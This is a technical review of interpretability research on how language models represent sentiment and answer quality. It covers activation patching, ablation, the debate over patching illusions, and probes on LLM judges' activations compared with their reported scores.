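In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five directions had cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.99 with each other, and at most 0.02 with a random direction. Tigges and colleagues conclude that all five approximate a single direction. Agreement among the four methods that use only activations is weak evidence that the model uses that direction. If positive and negative activations form two distant clouds, any reasonable method will find the direction from one cloud to the other. In the two-number judge, all four would return (1, 1)/√2 even though the score depended on b alone. The agreement with DAS is more informative because DAS optimises for an effect on the output, though its direction was about 29 to 43 degrees from the others.

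The direction reflects context as well as the connotations of individual words. In the sentence "Don't doubt it", the activation at "doubt" was negative in the early layers of GPT-2 small and positive in later layers, once the model had processed the negation. The sign flipped in 78 to 100 per cent of 27 such examples, depending on the method.

Tigges and colleagues tested whether each direction causally influences Pythia 1.4B's answers by patching along it between texts of opposite sentiment. They used template reviews with new adjectives, as well as 460 pairs of phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of one-sentence film reviews. The table gives the share of answers that flipped at whichever layer worked best.

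| Method | Template reviews (%) | Treebank (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100.0 | 53.5 |
| Linear probe | 86.4 | 16.8 |
| Difference of averages | 81.8 | 17.4 |
| K-means | 72.7 | 14.8 |
| Principal component | 72.7 | 12.3 |
| Random direction | 0.0 | 0.6 |

All the directions came from the templates, so the treebank results show that they generalise to real reviews. On those reviews, the DAS direction flipped three times as many answers as any other. That direction may be closer to what the model depends on, or the DAS search may have found an effect that the model doesn't ordinarily produce.

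The ablation test used Pythia 2.8B and treebank reviews that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100 per cent. Removing the DAS direction from every token at every layer lowered accuracy to 62 per cent. Guessing between two labels gives 50 per cent, so the model lost 38 of its 50 points above chance, or 76 per cent. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than one point.

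### Sentiment at the commas

When Tigges and colleagues removed the direction only at the commas, accuracy fell by 18 points, which is 36 per cent of the above-chance accuracy and almost half of the loss from removing it everywhere. The commas matter less by another measure, the gap between the model's scores for "positive" and "negative". Removing the direction everywhere shrank that gap by 71 per cent, while removing it only at the commas shrank it by 18 per cent, a quarter as much.

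A second experiment separated the effect of the words from that of the punctuation. Each prompt gave Pythia 2.8B a short story in which one character loves parties, another hates them, and both receive an invitation to a gala. The model then completed a sentence about how one of them feels, with "excited" or "nervous" as the relevant answers. Patching in the opposite preference, including the commas, reduced the gap between the two answers by 75 per cent. Patching only the words while holding the commas at their original values reduced it by 38 per cent, and patching only the commas reduced it by 37 per cent.

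In mediation analysis terms, with the commas' activations as z, the 37 per cent is the indirect effect and the 38 per cent is the direct effect. They add up to the total effect, which isn't guaranteed when both are measured from the original input. The researchers froze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws from every other, to stop the model from simply attending less to the altered commas. Freezing them probably also helped the two effects add up.

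This is evidence about the route because a comma has no sentiment of its own. Patching at the word "hates" might succeed only because later layers respond to that particular word and the direction separates it from "loves". Sentiment at a comma must have come from earlier words through attention. If changing the activation at the comma changes the answer, sentiment information passed through the comma on its way to the answer. A probe could show only that the information reached the comma. The comma might also carry the identity of the earlier word, but in the treebank test, ablating just the sentiment direction at the commas did about as much damage as replacing their whole activations with an average (18 points compared with 19).

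The model relied more on this route when the answer was further from the preferences. With no irrelevant text after the preferences, patching the full stops that ended them had 0.29 times the effect of patching the preceding words. The ratio rose to 0.63 with 10 irrelevant tokens and 1.15 with 22. Tigges and colleagues call this pattern summarisation, in which the model gathers information about a phrase at a neutral token and later uses it from there.

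### Sentiment about food, service and noise

In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied sentiment about a restaurant's food, service, ambiance and noise separately, because reviewers often like one aspect and dislike another. They gave GPT-2 large and Llama 2 a review followed by an unfinished sentence such as "The food was". They used LEACE to remove the one direction in the model's final state that separated positive from negative reviews of that aspect.

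To measure what remained, they used the model's own probabilities for positive and negative adjectives as the next word, so they needed no second probe. Their score is

erasure = 1 − I_q(C; H⊥) / I(C; H)

where C is the sentiment of the next adjective, H is the full state, H⊥ is the state without the direction, and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A score of 1 means that nothing remains.

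The subscript q marks a correction for correlated features. A diner who dislikes the food may well dislike the service too, so H⊥ could help predict the opinion of the food even if the researchers had removed exactly the right direction. Guerner and colleagues therefore pair each H⊥ with the removed part of other, randomly chosen states before computing the model's probabilities. For food in GPT-2 large, the score was 0.74 with this correction and 0.27 without it.

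Linear erasure removed most of the information about food in both models (0.74 in GPT-2 large and 0.76 in Llama 2). It removed most of the information about ambiance and noise only in GPT-2 large (0.84 and 0.78, compared with 0.39 and 0.29 in Llama 2). The removed direction also held roughly a quarter of the other information about the next word, so it wasn't purely about sentiment. Because the model computes its next word directly from the final state, the test shows that the model's wording depends on this information, but it doesn't show how earlier layers assembled it.

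### The patching illusion

Tigges and colleagues warned that DAS might push activations into states that no text would produce. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explained how this can make a model appear to use a direction that plays no part in its normal computation. The toy judge whose b stayed at zero had this problem. Its a carried the concept but had no effect on the output, which depended on b, and b never changed. Makelov and colleagues call a direction like a "disconnected" and one like b "dormant".

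To compare the possible patches, let the output be b itself, and let a be 1 for positive texts and 0 for negative ones, with b still at 0. Patching along u = (1, 1)/√2 from a positive text, (1, 0), into a negative one, (0, 0), gives

(0, 0) + (1/√2) × (1, 1)/√2 = (½, ½)

and the output rises from 0 to ½. Patching a alone, b alone or the whole state leaves the output at 0. Neither coordinate carries sentiment to the output, yet patching along their sum moves the output by half a unit. Ablation is vulnerable too: removing u from the positive state gives (½, −½) and an output of −½.

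Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a book to", the model prefers "Mary", the name that occurs once. Earlier research had found attention heads that record the position of the repeated name, and heads in later layers that use this record to choose the other name. An MLP between them seemed to contribute almost nothing. Its output matrix turns 3,072 hidden activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations have no effect on its output and can contain disconnected directions.

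They patched between sentences with the two names in opposite order. The table shows how much of the model's lead for the right name each patch removed. A figure of 100 per cent means the lead is gone, and a negative figure means it grew.

| What the patch replaces | In the MLP (%) | In the residual stream (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8 | 123.6 |
| The direction that DAS found | 46.7 | 140.7 |
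| That direction without its ignored part | 13.5 | 127.5 |
| The ignored part alone | 0 | 13.9 |

In the MLP, most of the effect disappears without the part that the output matrix ignores, and replacing the entire activation doesn't weaken the model's preference at all. In the residual stream the first three patches agree. (There, "ignored" means ignored by the three attention heads that choose the name.)

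Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard these effects as facts about the geometry of distributed representations, and argue that the test of dropping the ignored part can reject a direction that everyone accepts. Their example is a toy network from Makelov and colleagues that turns an input x into the state (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second coordinate plus the third, which equals x. The third coordinate clearly carries the input. The test removes the part of its direction that the output ignores, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). When the input is 1, patching in the third coordinate from input 5 makes the network output 5, but patching along the remainder makes it output only 1.8.

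That failure depends on keeping the remainder at its shortened length. Makelov and colleagues patch along unit vectors, and with the remainder rescaled to (0, 2, 1)/√5, the patched state is (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5. The accepted direction then passes the test, but so does the illusory direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2. This happens because the network's output depends on only one direction and every remainder points along it, so the toy network is too simple to show whether the test works.

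Wu and colleagues' empirical objections are stronger. Patching along the MLP direction flipped the answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, compared with 74.8 per cent for the residual-stream direction, so they say that DAS found nothing in the MLP. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components may share a signal, and that a component that removes half the lead would then matter even if it rarely flips the answer. They had also reported the effect for factual recall, where they trained each direction on one pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only return the other fact's answer, and that researchers should train on many examples and test on different ones. Makelov and colleagues had done this in the experiment with names.

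The whole-MLP patch matters most for the question of use, whether or not "illusion" is the right word. If replacing everything in the MLP doesn't reduce the lead, then the MLP has no net role in carrying the name's position to the answer in a normal run. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP might contain two real signals that cancel out, but they think this unlikely, partly because they still found directions with strong effects after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They recommend searching in the residual stream, since everything the model computes at a position has to pass through it.

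The sentiment results hold up fairly well against this objection. Tigges and colleagues intervened on the residual stream, and one of their directions was the difference between the average activations for positive and negative texts. A dormant coordinate has the same average for both, so it drops out of the difference and patching along the direction can't activate it. Patching along this direction flipped 82 per cent of answers on the templates but only 17 per cent on the treebank. The treebank figure is a more cautious estimate of the sentiment direction's influence than the 53.5 per cent from DAS. The 76 per cent loss in the ablation test is less secure, because that test used the DAS direction.

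### What later work kept

These experiments used older and mostly small models, so their percentages are weak evidence about current ones. But the shared direction also appears in newer models. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, tested Llama, Mistral and Gemma models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They described 221 events, each with a good and a bad outcome, in four tones and for four audiences, and computed a sentiment direction from some of the events. For the remaining events, the average difference between the models' representations of the good and bad versions had a cosine similarity of 0.95 to 0.98 with that direction.

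A single shared direction describes individual texts much less well than it describes averages. Removing it left 83 to 91 per cent of the length of the difference between the two versions of an event. Some of what remained depended systematically on tone and audience, and some may reflect differences in wording. Adding a tone component to Llama's activations moved its writing towards the intended tone in 92.8 per cent of comparisons, and 98.7 per cent of the outputs kept the right sentiment. These interventions deliberately left the shared direction unchanged, so they don't test whether the newer models use it to classify sentiment.

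*Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) extended the search to directions for particular emotions and looked for the components that produce them. Switching off the two to four highest-ranked neurons in each layer sharply reduced activation along an emotion's direction, and switching off as many as 128 had little further effect. Because the experiment measured activation along the direction, it identifies neurons that write the emotion into the residual stream, but not any later components that use it.

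## Features that track the quality of summaries better than the judge's own score

Quality is harder to change in isolation than sentiment. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied quality without intervening on the model. They compared two predictors of expert ratings, the judge's score and a probe on the judge's activations just before it outputs that score.

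### The score and the experts

Haldar and colleagues use SummEval, a collection of 1,600 news summaries that 16 older systems generated from 100 articles. Three experts rated every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence (whether the sentences build on each other), consistency (whether the article supports every claim), fluency (whether each sentence is well formed) and relevance (whether the summary keeps the important content). They treat the median of the three experts' ratings as the correct score. As judges, they use Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, open models with about 27 billion parameters each. For each criterion, the judge's input contains a definition, a description of what each score means, the summary and, except for fluency, the article.

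The judge then assigns a probability to every possible next token. Haldar and colleagues keep the probabilities of the tokens "1" to "5", rescale them to sum to 1, and round the expected score, Σ s·P(s), to the nearest whole number. For example, if the probabilities of 3, 4 and 5 are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the expected score is 3.9 and the reported score is 4.

They measure agreement with the experts by Krippendorff's alpha:

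α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Here D_o is the average disagreement between the two sources on the same summary, and D_e is the disagreement expected if all the scores were shuffled at random. α is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. On three criteria, the judges' α with the experts was between 0.48 and 0.64. On fluency, Gemma's α was −0.419 and Qwen's was −0.106, so both disagreed with the experts more than expected by chance.

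### Selecting the features

Haldar and colleagues recorded the residual stream at the last token of the prompt and passed it through sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained. Their main results come from layer 53, near the end of both models. Gemma's autoencoder has 16,384 features, but only 132 to 152 of them were ever active at this position, depending on the criterion. For Qwen, 182 to 213 of 81,920 features were ever active.

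To find the features that track quality, they set aside 320 summaries for testing and split the other 1,280 into high-scoring ones, which the experts rated 4 or 5, and low-scoring ones. Let p be the share of high-scoring summaries among those on which a feature is active, and π₀ the share among all 1,280. If the feature has nothing to do with quality, p should be close to π₀. Cohen's h measures the gap:

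h = 2(arcsin √p − arcsin √π₀)

Proportions near 0 or 1 vary less from sample to sample than proportions near one half, and the arcsine corrects for this. Haldar and colleagues call a feature selective if it meets both of two conditions: h is above 0.2 or below −0.2, and Fisher's exact test is significant at the 5 per cent level.

On fluency, 1,160 of the 1,280 summaries are high-scoring, so π₀ = 0.906. Suppose that a feature is active on 100 summaries, 80 of them high-scoring. Then

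h = 2(arcsin √0.8 − arcsin √0.906) = 2(1.107 − 1.260) ≈ −0.3

The feature counts as a sign of poor fluency because it is active on 20 low-scoring summaries, compared with about 9 expected by chance. Even so, four in five of the summaries that activate it are fluent. Fisher's test matters most for features that are rarely active. If π₀ is one half and a feature is active on only five summaries, all high-scoring, h is 1.57, but the feature fails the test because its p-value is 0.0625.

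This rule selected 42 to 87 features per criterion in Gemma and 44 to 75 in Qwen. Because Haldar and colleagues tested every feature without correcting for the number of tests, some could have passed by luck. They checked this by shuffling the expert ratings among the summaries and applying the rule again. Over 199 shuffles, it selected an average of 2 to 6 features per criterion.

The selected features also differ between criteria. When Haldar and colleagues selected features separately on two halves of the training summaries, the two sets overlapped by 86 per cent in Gemma when both were for the same criterion and by 62 per cent when they were for different criteria. In Qwen, the figures were 83 and 40 per cent. This is evidence against a single representation of overall quality for all four criteria.

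In seven of the eight combinations of judge and criterion, more features marked poor summaries than good ones. For consistency in Gemma, the count was 66 to 21. Judges may represent quality mainly as the absence of flaws, but Haldar and colleagues offer two less interesting explanations. One is that the definitions of three criteria tell the rater to deduct for errors. The other is that the groups of high-scoring and low-scoring summaries differ in size. On fluency, a feature active only on high-scoring summaries can reach an h of 0.62, while one active only on low-scoring summaries can reach −2.52, so features that mark poor fluency meet the rule more easily. On coherence, where the groups are nearly equal (622 and 658), the imbalance in features almost disappeared in Gemma and reversed in Qwen. Relevance is the exception, with a larger excess of flaw features in both judges than the group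 sizes would explain.

### Probes against scores

The probe computes a weighted sum of the selected features and uses four cut-points to convert it to a score from 1 to 5. Haldar and colleagues fitted it to the expert ratings of the 1,280 training summaries. They also fitted a second probe of the same kind whose only inputs were the judge's five score probabilities. The table gives each predictor's α with the experts on the 320 test summaries.

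| Judge and criterion | Reported score | Probe on score probabilities | Probe on selective features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, coherence | 0.500 | 0.511 | 0.681 |
| Gemma, consistency | 0.639 | 0.537 | 0.557 |
| Gemma, fluency | −0.419 | 0.380 | 0.558 |
| Gemma, relevance | 0.480 | 0.411 | 0.538 |
| Qwen, coherence | 0.590 | 0.521 | 0.683 |
| Qwen, consistency | 0.532 | 0.565 | 0.694 |
| Qwen, fluency | −0.106 | 0.392 | 0.600 |
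| Qwen, relevance | 0.521 | 0.355 | 0.592 |

The feature probe agreed with the experts more closely than the reported score did in seven of the eight cases, though both differences on relevance are small enough to be noise. The sparse autoencoder added little accuracy. A probe on all 5,376 numbers in Gemma's residual stream scored 0.679 on coherence, almost the same as the 0.681 from the probe on 74 features.

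To test whether the probes detected simple properties of the text, Haldar and colleagues used a probe on 13 surface statistics, including length, punctuation, repeated phrases and the share of words absent from the article. Its α was 0.138 on coherence and below zero on the other three criteria.

A probe could also use a less simple shortcut, identifying which system wrote a summary and predicting that system's usual rating, because summaries by the same 16 systems appear in both the training and test sets. The choice of system accounts for up to 31 per cent of the variance in ratings. Haldar and colleagues argue that such a probe would predict all four criteria about equally well, whereas features selected for a given criterion always predicted it better than the pooled features of all four. This isn't decisive, since a system's usual rating can differ between criteria, for example if it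 writes fluent summaries that are full of errors. Testing the probe on summaries by systems absent from the training set would be more convincing.

### What the fluency gap consists of

Gemma's α rises most strikingly for fluency, from −0.419 to 0.558. Much of that gap comes from the judge using a different part of the scale. Suppose the experts give every summary a 5 and a judge gives every summary a 3. They disagree on every summary, but if all the scores were shuffled together, about half of the pairs would match by chance. D_o is then twice D_e, and α is about −1, even though the judge has ranked no pair of summaries in the wrong order.

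Similarly, the judges here scored the summaries too low but ranked them slightly better than chance. The experts' median score was 5 for 86 per cent of the summaries. Gemma matched the experts' score only 13 per cent of the time, usually scoring lower when they differed. Its unrounded scores still had a weak positive rank correlation with the expert ratings (0.25), as did Qwen's (0.30).

A probe trained on expert ratings learns where on the scale experts put their scores, information the judge was not given. The probe on the score probabilities has the same advantage, and it alone closes 82 per cent of Gemma's fluency gap and 71 per cent of Qwen's. The feature probe still leads it by 0.178 for Gemma and 0.208 for Qwen, about five or six times the standard deviation of each difference. This remaining lead is a better estimate of what the activations add to the judge's output, and it is much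 smaller than the headline figures.

The judges may also have given low scores because SummEval's summaries are in lower case throughout, and the definition of fluency that the judges read mentions capitalisation errors and formatting problems. Haldar and colleagues acknowledge that their wording may have contributed. SummEval's crowd workers disagreed with the experts on fluency about as much as Gemma did, with an α of −0.39. If the judges marked the summaries down for missing capitals, they applied the written criterion more literally than the experts did, and their scores don't show a failure to report what the activations encode. The surface statistics can't rule this out, because a property that every summary shares can lower all of a judge's scores without helping a probe tell the summaries apart. Rescoring the summaries with their capitals restored would test this explanation directly.

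### Why this is evidence of encoding alone

A judge could produce the same table if it computed its score without using the selective features, or if it used all of them but weighted them differently from the experts, such as by counting a formatting fault as heavily as a broken sentence. Ablating the features would help distinguish these cases, but Haldar and colleagues did not intervene and describe their evidence as correlational by design.

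The features' descriptions give little reason to think that the features represent coherence or fluency. Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of features, had descriptions for 113 of Gemma's 140 distinct selective features. A small language model had written them from the texts that most activate each feature. Of the 140 features, 36 had descriptions about numbers or quantities and 21 about code or markup. A search for words related to the four criteria matched 13 per cent of the entries, mostly by accident, as when "code structure delimiters" matched on "structure". Only a few descriptions, such as "errors and mistakes", were obviously related to judging a summary.

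A feature that responds to arithmetic in web text may do something else while the model is judging. But Haldar and colleagues recorded the activations just before the judge outputs a number, and they suggest that the number features are involved in producing the score rather than in the assessment before it. If so, the judge may well use some of these features, but only to express an assessment it has already made.

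*Beyond Scores* (2026) applies causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to two judges fine-tuned to evaluate summaries, and reports that their attention patterns depend on the criterion being judged.

### Steering a verifier's strictness

Haldar and colleagues' study lacks an intervention, and they cite a steering experiment on a related kind of evaluator as an example of one. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies verifiers, which check the solution to a mathematics problem step by step. The verifier writes a paragraph about each step and ends with the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if it finds none. When Qwen3 8B missed an error, its paragraph often repeated the faulty calculation instead of redoing it. Zhou and colleagues therefore suspected that the model was already inclined to accept or reject a step before it wrote the paragraph,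 and that it encoded this inclination at the line break just before the paragraph.

They had the verifier check each of 500 flawed solutions 16 times, and kept the solutions on which it sometimes found the error and sometimes accepted everything. From these they computed

d_strict = (average state before a correct rejection) − (average state before a false acceptance)

Both averages come from the same solutions, so the difference between them is less likely to reflect which errors were easy to find. The researchers built a second direction, for leniency, from correct solutions that the verifier sometimes accepted and sometimes rejected. They added one of the directions at every line break between paragraphs while the verifier checked new solutions, and rescaled the result to its original length.

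At the most effective layer and strength, steering with the strictness direction made the verifier wrongly pass 33.3 per cent fewer flawed solutions. Steering with the leniency direction made it wrongly reject 56.5 per cent fewer correct solutions. The effect was concentrated around layer 22 of 36. Steering also changed the verifier's written checks. In one case, the unsteered verifier accepted a step that simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44, while the steered verifier flagged the error and gave the correct result, x + 59.

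The experiment shows causal influence, which the SummEval study does not test, but it does not show what the direction represents. Each direction reduced one kind of mistake but increased the other. This could happen if the direction represented only a general tendency to reject, or if it represented the verifier's estimate of whether the step is right. In the second case, adding the same vector everywhere would lower that estimate for both correct and faulty steps.

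Zhou and colleagues then made the steering depend on the solution. A separate probe uses the verifier's activations on the prompt to predict whether the whole solution is correct, and the method steers towards strictness or leniency accordingly. It doesn't steer at line breaks where the verifier's state already points in the intended direction. On the ProcessBench benchmark, this raised Qwen3 8B's F1, which combines its accuracy on correct and on flawed solutions, from 69.9 to 72.3. On a harder benchmark, a verifier fine-tuned for the task improved from 41.5 to 51.1. The gains suggest that the verifiers encode information about correctness that their ordinary verdicts don't fully use, though some of the improvement may instead come from the labelled solutions used to train the probe.

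### Readouts for practical use

Developers who only want better scores don't need to know whether the judge uses the information a probe finds. Several methods read a score for a single answer directly from a model's internal state.

The scores that judges write out can be inconsistent and can fail to separate better answers from worse ones. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, asked 12 judges to score each answer ten times. Even the most stable judges gave their most frequent score only 70 to 80 per cent of the time. The scores also bunched near the top of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 5, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored the preferred answer higher than the rejected one in 50.1 per cent of pairs and tied the two in 42.5 per cent.

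Girrbach and colleagues compared three replacements for the judge's written score: the expected score without rounding, the probability of "yes" when the prompt asks whether the answer is good, and a linear probe on the activations. The best choice depended on the judge. When they used the scores to rank pairs of answers, Phi-4 was right 74 per cent of the time with written scores from 1 to 10 and 80 per cent with the expected score. For Qwen3 14B, the expected score was worse than the written one (64 against 74 per cent), while the probe reached 78 per cent. But the probes were worse at matching individual ratings. Phi-4's probes had an average correlation of about 0.47 with the reference ratings, compared with 0.59 for its written scores.

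*Beyond the Surface* (Lai, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) found that scores from some middle layers matched human ratings better than scores from the last layer did. The paper introduced LAGER, a method that uses every layer. LAGER applies the model's output matrix to the state at each layer, as if the computation had ended there, to get a value for each score token. It then takes a weighted sum of each token's values across the layers, converts the sums into probabilities and computes the expected score. On three benchmarks, LAGER raised the average rank correlation with human ratings from 0.386 to 0.484 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.519 to 0.570 for Llama 3.3 70B.

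LAGER doesn't change the model's own output. The middle layers contribute to that output through the residual stream, but the weighted average over layers exists only in LAGER's calculation, and the model never uses it. More generally, a readout is useful if it agrees with the labels that matter to the developer, whether or not any later layer uses the same information. In the two-number judge whose score depended only on *b*, a readout of *a* would predict quality perfectly.

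In some cases the labels come from another model instead of people. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents INSPECTOR, which trains classifiers on the activations of small models to predict the scores that a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3, gives to solutions of mathematics and science problems. When Qwen3 1.7B was asked directly whether solutions to problems from the MATH benchmark were logical, its F1 was 15 per cent on a five-point scale and 51 per cent when it only had to separate good solutions from bad. Classifiers on its activations reached 59 and 84 per cent. These classifiers were also useful for choosing training data, since a student model trained on the solutions they ranked highest did about as well as one trained on DeepSeek's own selection.

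Li and colleagues conclude that small models encode the information needed for evaluation but that their outputs reflect it poorly. Their transfer tests suggest that much of what the classifiers learned was specific to each dataset. When classifiers trained on one set of mathematics problems were tested on another, F1 on the five-point scale fell to between 10 and 28 per cent. With two categories, always answering "bad" gives about 45 per cent on their balanced data, and half of the ten transfer results were below that. If the classifiers had found the standard of logic the model uses to judge, they should have worked on both sets.

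A probe may rank answers well while depending little on the judge's own standard. Girrbach and colleagues trained some of their probes without preference labels, using answers from stronger models as the good examples and answers from weaker models as the bad ones. These probes ranked pairs about as accurately as probes trained on labelled preferences. Both kinds were 78 per cent accurate for Qwen3 14B, and for Phi-4 the figures were 79 per cent without labels and 80 per cent with them. The probes trained without labels may have learned to recognise how the stronger models write. That would help them rank answers wherever stronger models give better ones, even if the judge's score did not depend on style.

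## Pairwise judges whose activations agree with people more than their verdicts do

Differences in how the judge and the experts used a five-point scale explained much of the gap on fluency. A pairwise judge only picks the better of two answers, so if a probe on its activations still agrees with people more often than its verdicts do, the scale can't be the reason. However, a pairwise judge may favour whichever answer comes first.

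### Two ways to train a probe on contrasting prompts

Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, build a prompt that contains, for example, two summaries and asks which is more coherent. They then supply the reply themselves, once ending in "Choice 1" and once in "Choice 2", and record the activations at that last token. Both versions contain the same summaries, so subtracting one activation vector from the other cancels most of what the summaries contribute. Two differences remain: the tokens "1" and "2" differ in the same way on every pair, and one reply is right while the other is wrong. Subtracting averages removes the constant difference between the tokens:

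d = (h₁ − μ₁) − (h₂ − μ₂)

Here h₁ and h₂ are the activations after "1" and "2" on the same pair, and μ₁ and μ₂ are their averages over all pairs.

The supervised probe is a logistic regression on d, fitted to people's choices. The unsupervised probe uses no labels and takes the first principal component of the vectors d, the axis along which they vary most. This assumes that the largest remaining difference is between being right and being wrong. A principal component has no sign, so someone still has to decide which end of the axis means "Choice 1".

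Maiya and colleagues tested models from four families, with 0.5 to 123 billion parameters. On MT-Bench, both probes reached an F1 of about 0.8 against the majority vote of human raters and scored higher than the prompted verdicts. On six other datasets, three of text quality and three of common-sense reasoning, the unsupervised probe beat verdicts averaged over both orders of each pair in every case except the smallest Qwen model. Supervised probes trained on 5,000 examples often did better than the unsupervised probe, and they also beat versions of Gemma 2 fine-tuned on the same number of examples.

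Labels helped less when the researchers moved a probe to another dataset. In Llama 3.1 70B, the unsupervised probes pointed in nearly the same direction whichever dataset they came from, and all of them scored 0.77 on the NEWSROOM collection of news summaries. The supervised probes mostly pointed in nearly perpendicular directions, and their scores on NEWSROOM ranged from 0.63 to 0.78. Maiya and colleagues suggest that training with labels makes a probe reflect the particular task more and a general feature of judgement less.

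They also tested whether the models use these directions by removing the probe's direction from the last token at every layer while a model gave its ordinary verdict on MT-Bench. F1 changed by at most 0.03 in each of five models, for both kinds of probe, which they count as evidence against use. This isn't conclusive, because another direction may carry the same information, as in the two-number judge. The probe also reads activations recorded after "Choice 1" is already in the text. The model may encode there whether a given reply fits, which may not be the information it uses one token earlier to choose a reply.

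### Verdicts that agree with people less often than a coin

Mukherjee and Sitaram looked for the same gap on material chosen to mislead judges. They studied 64 evaluators: 50 judges that write a verdict, 9 reward models, and 5 larger judges that they could probe but not intervene on. Their main result comes from the 50 judges on the adversarial part of LLMBar.

Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) describe how they built that benchmark in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*. Each of the 319 adversarial pairs has one answer that follows the instruction and one that doesn't but tends to look better. In the largest group, which has 134 pairs, the right answer is a weak model's reply to the actual instruction, and the wrong answer is a stronger model's or a person's reply to a similar but different instruction. Zeng and colleagues then had four judges based on ChatGPT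 compare the answers in each candidate pair in both orders, and discarded the pair if most of the eight verdicts were correct. They checked the remaining pairs by hand, and experts agreed with each other on 94 per cent of the benchmark.

This filtering helps explain how judges can do worse than chance. The set keeps pairs that the filtering judges got wrong in 2023, so other judges with the same biases will tend to get them wrong too. GPT-4, which was not used for filtering, averaged 73 per cent accuracy over the four adversarial groups with a plain prompt.

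The table gives agreement with the human label. All the figures except the one for the length rule are averages over the 50 judges.

| Method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Verdict, one order | 0.483 |
| Verdict, averaged over both orders | 0.456 |
| Always prefer the shorter answer | 0.799 |
| Probe on the residual stream | 0.846 |
| The same probe, nine surface features removed | 0.686 |
| The same probe, surface features removed and labels shuffled | 0.507 |

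The judges can do the task and produce the required format, since their median agreement on the easy pairs is 0.89. Position bias doesn't explain the low agreement either, because agreement falls when averaging over both orders cancels that bias. A judge that always picks the first answer is right half the time, so on this benchmark position bias pulls the score up towards 0.5 and partly hides the bias towards longer answers.

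The probe scores 0.846, but the length rule scores 0.799, so the probe may just have learned to favour short answers. The gap between 0.456 and 0.846 is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the judges encode which answer follows the instruction.

To separate content from surface, Mukherjee and Sitaram measured nine surface features of each pair, covering length, position, formatting and certain words. They regressed the activations on these features and trained the probe on what the regression left unexplained. Agreement dropped to 0.686, so much of the original lead came from surface features. The same procedure with shuffled labels gave 0.507, so the fitting itself does not produce the remaining accuracy. The probe beat its shuffled control in all 50 judges. It reached a similar 0.684 on a subset balanced so that length favoured neither answer, where the verdict reached 0.482.

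These controls cover only the features that Mukherjee and Sitaram measured, and the way LLMBar was built supplies another cue. In its largest group, the weaker model wrote the right answer. A probe could learn to pick that model's prose without encoding whether the answer follows the instruction. Removing length and formatting may not remove this cue, and cross-validation within LLMBar can't detect whether the probe relies on it.

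This problem affects a test by Maiya and colleagues less, because they trained their probes only on the ordinary LLMBar pairs and then applied them to the adversarial ones. In Llama 3.1 70B, the probes and the prompted verdicts all lost accuracy, but the probes lost less in every group except one. This supports the view that the activations encode something about following instructions, though it doesn't confirm the size of the gap in the table.

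### The people's standard or the judge's own

A supervised probe might agree with people because it learned their standard from its training labels. Suppose a judge's activations encode twenty properties of an answer, such as its tone and its overlap with the instruction, but the judge never combines them as people would. The probe can learn from the labels which weights reproduce people's choices. It can then agree with people more often than the verdict does, even though no part of the judge computed the assessment that the probe outputs. Shuffling the labels doesn't test for this, because it removes people's standard from the labels along with all their other information about the answers.

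Human labels alone can raise a judge's agreement with people substantially. In a comparison of four judges, Mukherjee and Sitaram used the same 256 human labels to train a probe and to apply a light form of fine-tuning called LoRA. On LLMBar, agreement rose from 0.437 for the verdict to 0.774 for the probe and 0.881 for the fine-tuned judge. Fine-tuning changes the judge's weights, so the 0.881 doesn't show what the original judge had encoded. The probe leaves the weights unchanged, but its training labels also add information that the judge didn't have.

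The probes mostly don't work on benchmarks they weren't trained on, which suggests they haven't found a general assessment inside the judge. A probe moved from LLMBar to RewardBench 2 did 0.29 worse. When probes were tested on a benchmark left out of training, they beat the judge's verdict on only one of eight. Training on several datasets together improved results on an unseen one by 0.03. So a large part of the supervised probes' advantage depends on labels from the benchmark being tested.

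Transfer between judges worked somewhat better. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested it with a smaller "lens" probe, which applies the model's own output matrix at each layer, as LAGER does, and weights the resulting numbers. On LLMBar this probe scores 0.758 when trained on the judge itself. When trained on 49 judges and applied to the fiftieth without any of its labels, it improved on that judge's verdict by 0.08 on average and beat the verdict for 78 per cent of judges. On JudgeBench and RewardBench 2 it was slightly worse than the verdict. Even on LLMBar, the probe was trained on people's labels for the other 49 judges, so the result shows that judges encode some of the same information in similar ways, but not that the standard is their own.

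The unsupervised probe of Maiya and colleagues answers the objection better because its direction doesn't depend on labels. On ordinary data, the probe agreed with people more often than the verdicts did, and its direction stayed nearly the same across datasets, so it probably picks up a general representation of which reply fits. However, removing that direction barely changed the verdicts.

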